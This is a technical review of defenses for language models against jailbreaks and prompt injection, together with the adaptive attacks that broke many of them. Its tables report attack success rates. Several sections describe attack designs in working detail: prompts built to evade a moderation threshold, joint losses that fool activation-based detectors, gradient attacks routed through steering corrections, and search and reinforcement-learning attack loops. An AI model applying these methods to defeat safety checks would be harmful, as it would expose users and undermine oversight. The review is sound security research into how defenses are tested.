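*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (TSA; Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) adjusts the embeddings of the user's prompt until the model's answer looks harmless. OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service that rates text, gives the answer a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 kinds of harm, and TSA uses the highest score. We call the prompt's embeddings X and the score of the resulting answer Φ(X).

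Backpropagation can't supply the gradient of Φ, because computing Φ involves writing out an answer and sending it to another company's service. Zeroth-order gradient estimation needs only the values of Φ. The program adds random noise U to the embeddings, records how the score changes, and repeats this N times:

g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ,

where μ is the scale of the noise. Noise that raised the score gets a positive weight and noise that lowered it gets a negative one, so g points roughly towards more harmful answers, and the program moves the other way.

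Suppose the prompt were a single embedding of two numbers, (0.30, 0.50), with an answer that scores 0.60. With μ = 0.1, the noise (1, −1) lowers the score to 0.50 and the noise (0.5, 1) raises it to 0.65. The weights are −1 and 0.5, and

g = ½ [−1 × (1, −1) + 0.5 × (0.5, 1)] = (−0.375, 0.75).

Scaled to length 1, this is (−0.45, 0.89). A step of 0.2 in the opposite direction gives the new embedding (0.39, 0.32).

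The full procedure is as follows:

1. Generate an answer and score it. Stop if the score is below 0.1.
2. Otherwise make eight noisy copies of the embeddings, and generate and score an answer from each.
3. Compute g, scale it to length 1 and move the embeddings a fixed distance against it.
4. If the result points too far away from the original embeddings, pull it back.
5. Repeat up to ten times and keep the embeddings with the lowest score.

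Each successful step therefore takes ten answers: the original, eight noisy ones, and one to check the result. The defender doesn't need gradients but must be able to insert embeddings, so the method won't work through an API that accepts only text.

### What TSA achieved on fixed prompts

Saglam and Kalogerias tested five open models on the 400 direct requests in HarmBench and on 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, which language models had written using tactics from real users. The table shows how many prompts led to answers that the API flagged, without and with TSA. The steps and times are averages for the jailbreaks that needed optimization, measured on two A6000 processors.

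| Model | Jailbreaks flagged | Direct requests flagged | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 2.1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 | 1.0 | 12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 1.8 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 | 5.7 | 21 |

On Llama 3.1, the other defenses Saglam and Kalogerias tried left between 85 and 199 of the jailbreaks flagged. They suggest that Gemma did worse because its embeddings are small or its safety training is limited, and they describe TSA as amplifying a model's existing alignment. They call the moderation service the main bottleneck, but by their own timings it accounts for only 10% to 35% of the time in the table.

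The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same API guided the search and judged the answers. TSA continues until the API's score is below 0.1, so a successful run is very unlikely to end with a flagged answer. It is more informative that one or two steps were usually enough.

A control experiment ran TSA on 210 harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, and the average harm score didn't rise for any model. But a needless refusal or gibberish would also get a low harm score. TSA leaves a prompt unchanged if the first answer scores below 0.1, which protects most harmless requests. The control doesn't establish whether the new answers were still useful for the few prompts that TSA does change.

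The search also probably does not follow a gradient closely. An average jailbreak in the test has 142 tokens, which on Llama 3.1 makes about 580,000 adjustable numbers. Eight random directions cover almost none of that space. Even for a perfectly smooth score, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would be about √(8/580,000), or 0.004, an angle of 89.8 degrees. The noisy copies also lie about 76 units from the original prompt, while the step that follows is 1.3 units long. Saglam and Kalogerias found that one noisy copy worked about as well as eight on Llama 3.1, and they concluded that the direction doesn't need to be precise.

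Perhaps the direction of the adjustment hardly matters, and any small change disrupts a jailbreak written for the unmodified embeddings. An obvious control would take a random step of the same length, with the same check on the answer and the same number of retries, but the reported comparisons don't include one. If random steps worked as well, an attacker could respond as attackers did to randomized image defenses, by searching for prompts that still work after many different steps.

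### Harmful answers with low moderation scores

The moderation score is TSA's proxy objective, and an informed attacker would look for answers that are harmful but score below 0.1. The search then never starts, and TSA releases the answer unchanged. Writing h(y) for the moderation score of an answer y and J(y) for an independent judge's rating of how harmful it is, the attacker looks for a prompt that

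maximizes J(y) subject to h(y) < 0.1.

This takes only black-box access to the chatbot, because anyone can query the moderation service. An attacking model could rewrite a request repeatedly, as in PAIR, using both scores as feedback. But running TSA on all 256,000 candidates in a standard GCG run, at 12 seconds each, would take over a month on the same hardware, so a sensible attacker would run it only on the few most promising prompts.

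Saglam and Kalogerias didn't test this attack, and they didn't regenerate any other attack with TSA in place. All their prompts came from fixed collections and weren't optimized even against the five undefended models. They scored only the first 128 tokens of each answer, reasoning that harm would be apparent by then. That may be true of old jailbreaks, but an attacker who knew the limit would look for answers that turn harmful later.

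A plain filter that blocks any answer scoring 0.1 or more would have left no flagged answers on any of the five models, including Gemma, and it needs one generated answer per prompt. It is also at least as secure as TSA, because both release an answer whose first score is below 0.1. Otherwise, the filter releases nothing, while TSA releases a new answer that might be harmful in a way the API doesn't detect. Any advantage of TSA must therefore come from giving people a useful answer where the filter gives none.

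TSA would hold up as a defense only if the attack above succeeded barely more often against it than against the filter, according to a judge not used in the search, and if people with harmless questions found the new answers useful. Even without an attacker, it would help to have a separate judge read the 1,782 answers from undefended Llama 3.1 that the API didn't flag, since TSA would have left most of them unchanged.

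Saglam and Kalogerias tried reversing the search to raise the score, but it produced nothing meaningfully harmful. They take this as indirect evidence that safety training makes low-compute attacks near a refused prompt difficult. But nearly all refusals score close to zero, so the differences between their scores are mostly noise and can't guide the search. An attacker with the weights would instead use the gradient of L_adv, which changes even while the model is refusing. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites earlier research that found aligned models vulnerable to attacks of this kind on continuous inputs.

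*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes Token Highlighter, which also changes the prompt's embeddings but uses one true gradient instead of a search. Token Highlighter takes L_adv for an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here's", as GCG does, measures how strongly each token in the prompt affects that loss, and weakens the most influential tokens. An attacker could get around this by choosing a different loss, so a suitable test would be to search for jailbreaks that make the response open differently or that spread their influence evenly over the prompt. To pass, Token Highlighter would have to keep the success rate low without weakening so many tokens that ordinary requests lose their meaning.

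### A trained network that inserts one embedding

Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO), the defense that Obidov and colleagues promote in their comparison of fixed prompts, does all its optimization before deployment. The researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model to find the layer where the two groups' activations differ most. In their five models, this layer lies 62% to 81% of the way through. For each user prompt, a small network converts the layer's activations at the prompt's last token into one embedding. DDPO inserts this embedding into the same layer, next to the prompt, and keeps it there for the whole answer.

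If e(x) is the embedding for the prompt x, the training loss is

λ₁ × [−log p(refusal | x, e(x))] for harmful prompts, plus λ₂ × [−log p(helpful answer | x, e(x))] for harmless ones.

Training changes only the small network, which has about four million weights for a model with 4,096 activations per token. In use, the network runs once per prompt without searching, so only its output depends on the prompt. DDPO therefore needs far less compute than TSA, but the network has to handle new attacks using only what it learned in training.

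The training included 50 examples of GCG and hand-written jailbreaks. Obidov and colleagues tested nine types of attack with 230 new prompts each: plain harmful requests, hand-written jailbreaks, PAIR, and six methods that search for strings with gradients (GCG, a version of GCG that optimizes one suffix for many requests, AutoPrompt, PEZ, GBDA and UAT). The average success rate fell from 59.5% to 0.4% on DeepSeek, from 71.2% to 1.0% on OpenChat and from 35.4% to 0.7% on Vicuna. None of the fixed prompts came close to this on DeepSeek or OpenChat. Seven of the nine types were absent from the training, but five of those seven search for strings much as GCG does. PAIR, which does not, is a better test of whether the defense generalizes, and its success rate on OpenChat fell from 97% to 4%.

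DDPO also caused few needless refusals. With it, the models answered 93% to 98% of the harmless prompts that look suspicious. Llama 2 answered 93%, whereas without a defense it had properly answered 69%. General knowledge scores stayed within two points of the originals.

The fixed embedding that Obidov and colleagues inserted in a middle layer, which backfired on OpenChat and Vicuna, was trained on the same data as DDPO. With the fixed embedding, attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time on DeepSeek and 12.3% on Llama 3, compared with 0.4% and 0.8% with DDPO. Inserting five or ten embeddings instead of one made no consistent difference. DDPO's benefit therefore seems to come from distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, which makes it similar to detectors that use activations. The main difference is that DDPO inserts an embedding where a detector would block the prompt.

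### Misleading the feature extractor

Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and can use white-box methods. But they don't report regenerating any of the nine attacks with DDPO in place, so their results don't show how well DDPO works against that attacker.

The missing test is fairly easy to set up. Every part of DDPO has a usable gradient, so GCG can run on the model and the small network together. That should be the minimum. A better attack would also push the activations h(x) that the network receives towards c, their average for harmless prompts:

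minimize L_adv(x) + λ‖h(x) − c‖², with the embedding e(x) in place.

The first term makes compliance more likely, and the second makes the network produce the embedding it would give a harmless prompt. *Revisiting JBShield* describes research in which attackers already used this combination. They optimized jointly for a harmful answer and harmless-looking activations, and systematically bypassed defenses that monitor activations.

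If an attacker gets the network to treat a harmful prompt as harmless, the model could be less safe than it was without a defense. DDPO trains the embedding for harmless prompts to encourage a helpful answer, and on Llama 2 it turned many refusals into answers. The same embedding may make the model more likely to answer a harmful prompt. There is weak evidence of this on Llama 3, where plain harmful requests succeeded 2.6% of the time with DDPO and 1.3% without it, though 2.6% is only six prompts.

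DDPO would need to keep the success rate of the joint attack well below that of an equally thorough attack on the undefended model, at the same setting where it answers over 90% of harmless prompts. OpenChat and DeepSeek would be the best models to test because they comply with most attacks when undefended, so they would rarely refuse an attack that the network misses. The attacker should also try many values of λ and many restarts, since the two terms can pull the search in different directions.

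### Correcting the activations at every token

DDPO computes its adjustment from the prompt alone. Two other defenses check the activations as the model writes each token of the answer and correct any that look unsafe.

In SaP (Safety Polytope), which Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, introduced, the safe region is a shape with flat faces. Each face is a linear rule that the defender learns from answers labeled safe or unsafe. If the activations h break a rule, the program takes 100 gradient steps to find activations h′ that reduce

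‖h′ − h‖₁ + λ × (total amount by which h′ breaks the rules),

along with a small term that rewards a margin of safety. The model continues from h′.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replaced the linear rules with small neural networks and the search with a formula. They combine the networks into one function B(h), which is positive in the region they consider safe. If v is the change in the activations since the previous token, the corrected activations are h + k∇B, where

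k = max(0, −(∇B · v + αB) / ‖∇B‖²).

This is the smallest correction that moves B in the right direction fast enough, where α sets the required speed. It takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on a small model, compared with 191 for SaP.

Tran and colleagues prove that, under certain local assumptions, each correction multiplies the violation by at most e^(−α), which is a reduction of at least about 10% when α is 0.1. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers the learned function B but not the text itself.

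Both groups tested a published jailbreak method called Adaptive Attack, which Tran and colleagues describe as optimizing explicitly against the defended model. The table gives Tran and colleagues' results. Each cell lists the average success rate of nine static attacks, then the success rate of Adaptive Attack.

| Model | No defense | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% / 70% | 8.0% / 67% | 0.0% / 53% |
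| Ministral 8B | 51.2% / 74% | 23.9% / 70% | 0.8% / 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% / 72% | 6.9% / 76% | 1.3% / 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% / 62% | 5.4% / 63% | 0.7% / 25% |

On Gemma 2, BarrierSteer stopped every static attack, but Adaptive Attack still succeeded about half the time. SaP gave almost no protection against Adaptive Attack. Chen, As and Krause had measured very different attack success rates for SaP: 2% on Llama 2, 14% on Ministral and 100% on Qwen2. Tran and colleagues trained the defenses on one set of harmful requests and tested them on another, and they point out that earlier tests sometimes reused training requests. This may explain part of the gap on Llama 2, where Tran and colleagues measured 76% instead of 2%, but the gap is so large that the implementations probably differ too.

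BarrierSteer's results also depend heavily on α. Tran and colleagues write that they set it to 0.01, but their figures for Gemma 2, Ministral and Llama 2 match the ones they list elsewhere for 0.1. At 0.01, Adaptive Attack succeeded 73%, 61% and 19% of the time on these models. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 1 reduced the attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal, up from 29%.

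Even the 2% on Llama 2 is weak evidence, because just adding a reminder to be responsible also held Adaptive Attack to 2% on that model, though it made Llama 2 refuse 68% of the harmless prompts. An attack that fails against one extra instruction probably depends on details that a person could change. Nasr and colleagues object to testing defenses with such generic attacks.

A proper attack on BarrierSteer would follow the gradient through the correction formula and favor harmful answers for which B stays positive at every token. This looks harder than defeating DDPO, because the attacker has to control the activations throughout the answer, where the harmful content itself affects them. For SaP, the attacker could let the 100 steps finish, treat the resulting correction as a constant and take the gradient of the rest of the computation. Croce and colleagues did this to an image defense that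 also adjusts activations by gradient descent, and its accuracy fell from 34.5% to 5.6%. SaP and BarrierSteer would have to resist such attacks on requests absent from their training while keeping the answers coherent. Chen, As and Krause report that SaP often made Ministral's answers incoherent under attack.

### The image-domain checklist

Croce and colleagues ended their study of image defenses with six recommendations for testing defenses that adapt while in use. The table applies them to the attacks reported for these four defenses.

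| Recommended test | TSA | DDPO | SaP and BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attacks from the undefended model | No | Apparently | Yes |
| Run black-box attacks on the defended model | No | No | One |
| Follow gradients through the whole defense | No | No | No |
| Approximate any gradients that fail | No | Not needed | No |
| Average over randomness or fix the seed | No | Not needed | Not needed |
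| Design an attack for this defense | No | No | No |

Some of the advice has to be adapted for text. For images, Croce and colleagues recommend transferring every altered image, including those that came close to fooling the undefended classifier but failed. For language models, the equivalent is keeping suffixes that made a harmful answer much more likely but didn't produce one. Some of these may succeed once DDPO or TSA is applied, since both change how the model responds. Fixing the random seed would also show how much of TSA's success comes from unpredictable noise.

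Croce and colleagues add that an adaptive attack should do better than a non-adaptive one, and that something is probably wrong with it if it doesn't. *CounterSteer* (2026), which suppresses prompt injections by steering activations, was tested carefully but still illustrates this difficulty. The researchers ran GCG on 52 examples with the exact deployed defense in place, for up to 500 steps each, and confirmed that 49 of the searches had converged. Two attacks succeeded (3.8%, confidence interval 1.1% to 13.0%).

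That is a much better test than replaying old prompts, but the attack may have been weak. Without the defense, plain injections succeeded on 26 of the 52 examples, and the optimized suffixes did no better. *CounterSteer* acknowledges that the results on the undefended model therefore don't show that the attack is strong. One of the two successful attacks worked only when the defense was on, so a test that transferred attacks from the undefended model would have missed it.

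## What adaptive attacks did to language-model defenses

Few developers try as hard to break their own defenses as *CounterSteer*'s developers did. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defenses that others had published. The defenses' developers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero for most of them, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

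"The Attacker Moves Second" attributes the defenses' original success to weak tests. Defenders usually replayed a fixed list of old prompts, or ran a general-purpose program such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defense. The paper describes this as worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

### How the attacks searched

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them by running them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes new ones. Nasr and colleagues used four versions, which need different amounts of access.

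The gradient version is the original GCG, which requires white-box access. They used it against only one defense, RPO's optimized suffix.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model without safety training writes the prompts after receiving the methods section of the paper that describes the defense. In each session, it sends a prompt, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. Each goal gets 32 sessions, and the training algorithm adjusts the attacking model's weights to favor what worked best. The score includes the probability that the target model assigned to the words the attacker wanted, so this version needs black-box access with probabilities.

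In the search version, which changes no model's weights, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier attempts and their results and writes eight new attempts at each step. A second model rates the results from 1 to 10, rather than just recording success or failure, so that the search has something to build on before its first success. The program also keeps the best attempts of different lengths and kinds so that it doesn't settle on one idea too early. It needs only the system's output and, where there is a detector, the detector's verdict and confidence score. It stops if it hasn't succeeded after 800 queries.

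The human version was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed prompt injections into a web page and watched the assistant's reasoning and actions as it processed them.

The study assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power because it aimed to test whether each defense works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. But the search rarely needed its full budget and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

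### Prompts and detectors

Eight of the twelve defenses protect assistants against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested these on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with emails, calendars and chat messages. An attack succeeds if the assistant carries out the injected action. The table gives results for six of these defenses. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. The other four are injection detectors. Each attack success rate (ASR) cell shows the rate for AgentDojo's standard injection template, followed by the rate for the search. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

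| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |

According to the paper's main text, the two prompting defenses had static rates as low as 1%, and the search raised both above 95%. The 1% comes from using Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had already retrained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, that model's static rate was 5%. On Gemini, Spotlighting only reduced the static rate from 30% to 28%.

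GPT-5 Mini is a partial exception to the 95% claim. The static template never worked on it, with or without a defense, so a developer who tested only that template on that model could have reported a perfect score for any defense. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several parallel runs per scenario, would also break GPT-5 Mini. They may be right, since they report that results vary a lot between runs, but that variation also makes it hard to tell how much of the 28-point difference is due to Spotlighting.

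PIGuard did best among the detectors, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed by almost half. A detector that blocks so much harmless text will stop some attacks by accident. It is unclear whether any of its resistance would remain if its developers reduced the false alarms to a practical level. Many successful injections read like routine office notes, so a stricter detector would probably block real notes too.

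### Retrained models and a secret key

Meta-SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. The retraining did slow the search down, to a median of 37 queries before the first success, compared with 14 for the ordinary Llama 3.3.

The other four defenses faced the reinforcement-learning attack. StruQ, which also retrains a model to ignore injections, failed in every case. Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce gibberish when it starts to write something harmful, but the attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. The attack's success rate against RPO was 98%, and GCG's was 96%. In Zhou and colleagues' own adaptive test of RPO, GCG had succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna and never on Llama 2. Both tests nominally used the same algorithm, so the gap probably comes from the target model, the settings or the judge. A low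 GCG score can therefore be weak evidence that a defense works.

Data Sentinel gives a detector model the untrusted text, with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore everything else, and treats the text as safe if the model repeats the key. The attacker had to get past this check and also make the assistant do a different task, such as sorting spam when the user had asked about a text's sentiment. The attack got past the check every time, and the assistant did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defense. The early attempts all failed, so someone who had stopped after the first rounds would have called the defense robust. Partway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked and improved them quickly.

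Nasr and colleagues compare the retrained models' failure to that of image models given weak adversarial training. They argue that only training against an attacker that optimizes during the training itself has produced real robustness. But RPO and Data Sentinel were both trained that way, and they failed too. The attack used in training also has to be strong, as it does for images, and no text attack is as reliable as projected gradient descent is on images.

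### People against programs

The contest and the search both covered 29 scenarios, each pairing a defense with a model. Each scenario had at least one contestant who succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

This comparison favors the human participants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching or PromptGuard, at most 1.3% worked.

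The contest also included undefended versions of the same tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 44% with it. For most models, submissions also succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. These defenses are unlikely to make a model that much more vulnerable. Participants chose their challenges without knowing which ones had a defense, so the two groups of submissions may have differed in skill and effort. Still, the results provide no evidence that either defense made the task reliably harder.

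The best way to break an image defense is to write a program that follows the gradient, and people editing pixels by hand can't compete. The gradient is much less useful for attacking text. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on text. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 candidates, whereas the search usually needed fewer than 100 queries for its first success. The comparison is rough because the goals were different, but surviving GCG alone is weak evidence that a defense is robust.

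### Gradient attacks on small agents

Gradients can still be enough for an attack when the model is small and the goal is narrow. Seven months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had used them against eight defenses for assistants that use tools. The attacker had white-box access to both the assistant and the defense, and wanted the assistant to call a particular tool. The test used 100 cases from InjecAgent and two assistants, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B.

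They adapted the search to each defense. For detectors, the attack minimized

α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect,

where L_attack is low when the assistant is likely to call the attacker's tool and L_detect is low when the detector is likely to pass the text. One of the detectors was an earlier test subject in this literature's usual lineup, Protect AI's, and its detection rate fell from 61% to 1% on the Vicuna assistant and to 10% on the Llama one. Against a filter for improbable text, they used a program that writes more fluent strings. Against paraphrasing, they optimized text that would still contain a working attack after the paraphraser had rewritten it.

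Every adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. Without any defense, the original hand-written injections had worked 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. The rise on Llama from 9% to over 50% shows that optimized injections are much stronger than hand-written ones. But the comparison doesn't include optimized injections against the undefended assistant, so the defenses may have provided some protection.

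### The search for a standard attack

Designing a new attack for every defense takes skill and time. Image researchers partly solved this problem with AutoAttack, which anyone can run on a new classifier. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) proposes an equivalent for jailbreaks. It criticizes the attacks of Nasr and colleagues for needing manual adaptation, a lot of computation and closed models that other researchers can't use.

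The proposed attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), needs only black-box access without probabilities. It works like this:

1. An attacking model with eight billion weights writes prompts of 32 tokens for a harmful request.
2. The target system answers them, and a judge scores how harmful each answer is.
3. The program pairs prompts that scored high with prompts that scored low, and trains the attacking model to prefer the high-scoring ones.
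4. The improved model writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

The IHO paper calls its attack "adapting" and reserves "adaptive" for attacks that people design by hand against one defense. IHO still re-optimizes against the defended system, which is a stronger test than most defenses face in their own papers.

The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) on 60 requests from JailbreakBench, with 512 answers per request. All the models are versions of Llama 3 8B. Latent adversarial training trains a model to withstand changes to its activations, and continuous adversarial training does the same for changes to its embeddings.

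| Defense | GCG | Best earlier attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 32% | 62% |
| Circuit Breakers and a detector | Not applicable | 13% | 35% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 42% | 57% |

On the undefended model, IHO only matched an older method that retries with random spelling changes, but it has an advantage when there is a defense. GCG, which uses white-box access, never beat Circuit Breakers, whereas IHO succeeded on 62% of requests using only the text. GCG's failure may come from its objective, which a model can satisfy by opening with agreement and then producing gibberish, though in an image classifier the same pattern would suggest gradient masking.

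All four defenses still lowered IHO's success rate, and Circuit Breakers with a detector roughly halved it. On 40 new requests, though, that combination allowed 57%, compared with 80% for the undefended model.

IHO also worked on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model available through an API, with an additional content filter whose design the provider doesn't disclose. Within 128 attempts per request, an attacking model trained directly on GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on 85% of requests, and one trained on an open Qwen model succeeded on 92.5%. The two earlier methods reached 22.5% and 27.5%. The researchers also wanted to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, even though they had a research access grant. Most benchmarks don't include account suspension as a defense.

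If IHO became the standard test, developers could start designing defenses to pass it. Nasr and colleagues warn against this, because automated attacks can show that a defense is broken but not that it is robust.

### Judges near chance

IHO optimizes the score of an automatic judge, so it may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. To measure how serious this problem is, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. One automatic judge flagged answers that seemed harmful, and people reviewed 6,642 of those answers and rated only 1,437 as harmful.

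They then tested four other judges on answers that the first judge had flagged, half of them harmful and half harmless. The judges were right little more than half the time, and combining several didn't help, because they often made the same mistakes. The sample left out the plain refusals that almost any judge would get right, so the result applies only to flagged answers, but those are the ones that determine an attack success rate.

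The errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts and count any flagged answer as a success. Best-of-N, the random-spelling method, can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, so it produces many false alarms. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate before correction for these errors and the lowest afterward.

The developers of IHO corrected their own results in a similar way, treating each flagged answer as an independent chance of real success. If 30% of flagged answers are truly harmful, one gives a 30% chance that the attack worked and five give 83%. Independence is an optimistic assumption when the answers come from similar prompts. According to their human labels, automatic judges had overstated ASRs by up to 213%, enough to make a true rate of 20% appear as about 63%. One person labeled the answers, without knowing which attack or defense had produced them.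 After correction, IHO still did considerably better than the strongest earlier attack, though its result on Circuit Breakers fell noticeably.

This problem doesn't affect most of Nasr and colleagues' findings. In AgentDojo, software checks whether the assistant took an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. StruQ's test looks for a fixed phrase, and Data Sentinel's measures accuracy on a task with known answers. Only the results for RPO and Circuit Breakers depend on a judgment about harm, and the researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand. This was warranted because the attacking model found ways to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, it learned to repeat a phrase, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text.

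### What AI companies report

By 2026, the companies' own tests reflected some of these lessons. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in its September 2026 system card when it warns that fixed attack lists give a false sense of security. The card reports tests with both fixed and adaptive attacks, which gave conflicting results.

The fixed list contains 1,804 injections that the security firm Gray Swan selected from public contests because they worked on many models. The adaptive test uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight to attack coding assistants. The last two columns show the number of scenarios, out of 40, in which Shade succeeded at least once in 200 attempts. Probes are programs that inspect incoming data for injections before the model acts on it.

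| Model | Fixed list, 15 attempts | Shade, without probes | Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 is the most robust model on the fixed list, where attacks on coding scenarios succeeded 0.3% of the time. Shade, however, broke 31 of 40 coding scenarios with Fable 5.1. Opus 5 did better against Shade despite its worse score on the fixed list, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did better still, with seven scenarios broken. The tests use different scenarios, but a buyer who relied on the fixed list would wrongly expect Fable 5.1 to resist a determined attacker better than Opus 5.

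Shade isn't fully adaptive here. Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on new ones, so a newer model may look safer only because it differs from the old ones. The test may also make models look less safe than they are, because Shade trains on the same 40 scenarios it is tested on. Anthropic calls this a permissive threat model, since real attackers rarely know their target so well and risk being detected with every attempt.

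Fixed lists of attacks also change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The September card gives 4.8%, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its list. The article also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser assistant in 129 scenarios. For its September browser test, Anthropic reused attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7. If the Opus 5 test worked the same way, its result shows that old attacks no longer work on the protected product, but is much weaker evidence about new ones.

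Models have still improved. The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.7% of the time within ten attempts, though the set of attacks was different.

Most comparable figures for Google and OpenAI come from Gray Swan tests that Anthropic reported. On the September list, the best non-Anthropic model was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%. Earlier rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. In February 2026, VentureBeat's coverage of the Opus 4.6 system card described Anthropic as the only developer that publishes such numbers. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

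A developer can publish its figures and still summarize them unfairly. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that the June 2026 card reported weaker blocking of prompt injections "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

### Defenses that held

A few recent defenses have done well against attackers who adapt. *AttriGuard* (2026) tries to determine whether the user's request or outside text caused each action an assistant is about to take. Its developers attacked it with a version of the search by Nasr and colleagues, allowing 200 queries for each of 61 AgentDojo cases. The attack succeeded in four cases (6.6%) with Gemini and six (9.8%) with Llama. More queries helped the attack against rival defenses but not against AttriGuard.

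That is a serious test, and 200 queries is about where the original search stopped improving. But with so few cases, the true rate for Llama could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The developers also used a stricter setting than usual, which may block more legitimate actions. They found that an attacker can get a harmful action past the check by removing the commanding language from the injection. A person who concentrated on this weakness might do much better than the program.

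*CoER* (2026) trains the defending model and an attacking model together. The attacker can inject text several times during a task and adjusts to the defender's responses. Across seven kinds of task, this training reduced the adaptive ASR from 41.3% to 0.2% and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 39.6% to 76.2%. The method is close to the adversarial training that worked for images. But RPO also looked robust against the kinds of attack used in its own training, so the crucial test is a new attacker trained from scratch against the finished model, like the one in *PISmith* that defeated a version of Meta-SecAlign.

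Some defenses, such as CaMeL, have the assistant plan its actions before it reads any untrusted data, so an injected email can't add a step to the plan even if the model would follow the email's instructions. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their evaluation because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they chose. They add that the approach suits only some tasks and makes assistants noticeably less useful. For example, an assistant can't plan everything in advance if the user asks it to do whatever an email says.

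*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes another structural defense and proves that untrusted text can't authorize an action. Adaptive attackers, including one with full inside knowledge, failed to get around this in all 12 attempts. Twelve failures would be weak evidence on their own, but here they only serve as a check on the proof. The proof covers only what the system is allowed to do, so an injection could still distort the text of an answer. An ordinary defense guards against that, and it stopped 94% of static attacks.

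### From twelve defenses to the rest

Nasr and colleagues write that a defense can't count as robust if any adaptive attack breaks it. It is fair to apply that standard to the twelve defenses they broke, but those results alone don't show that defenses of this kind fail in general.

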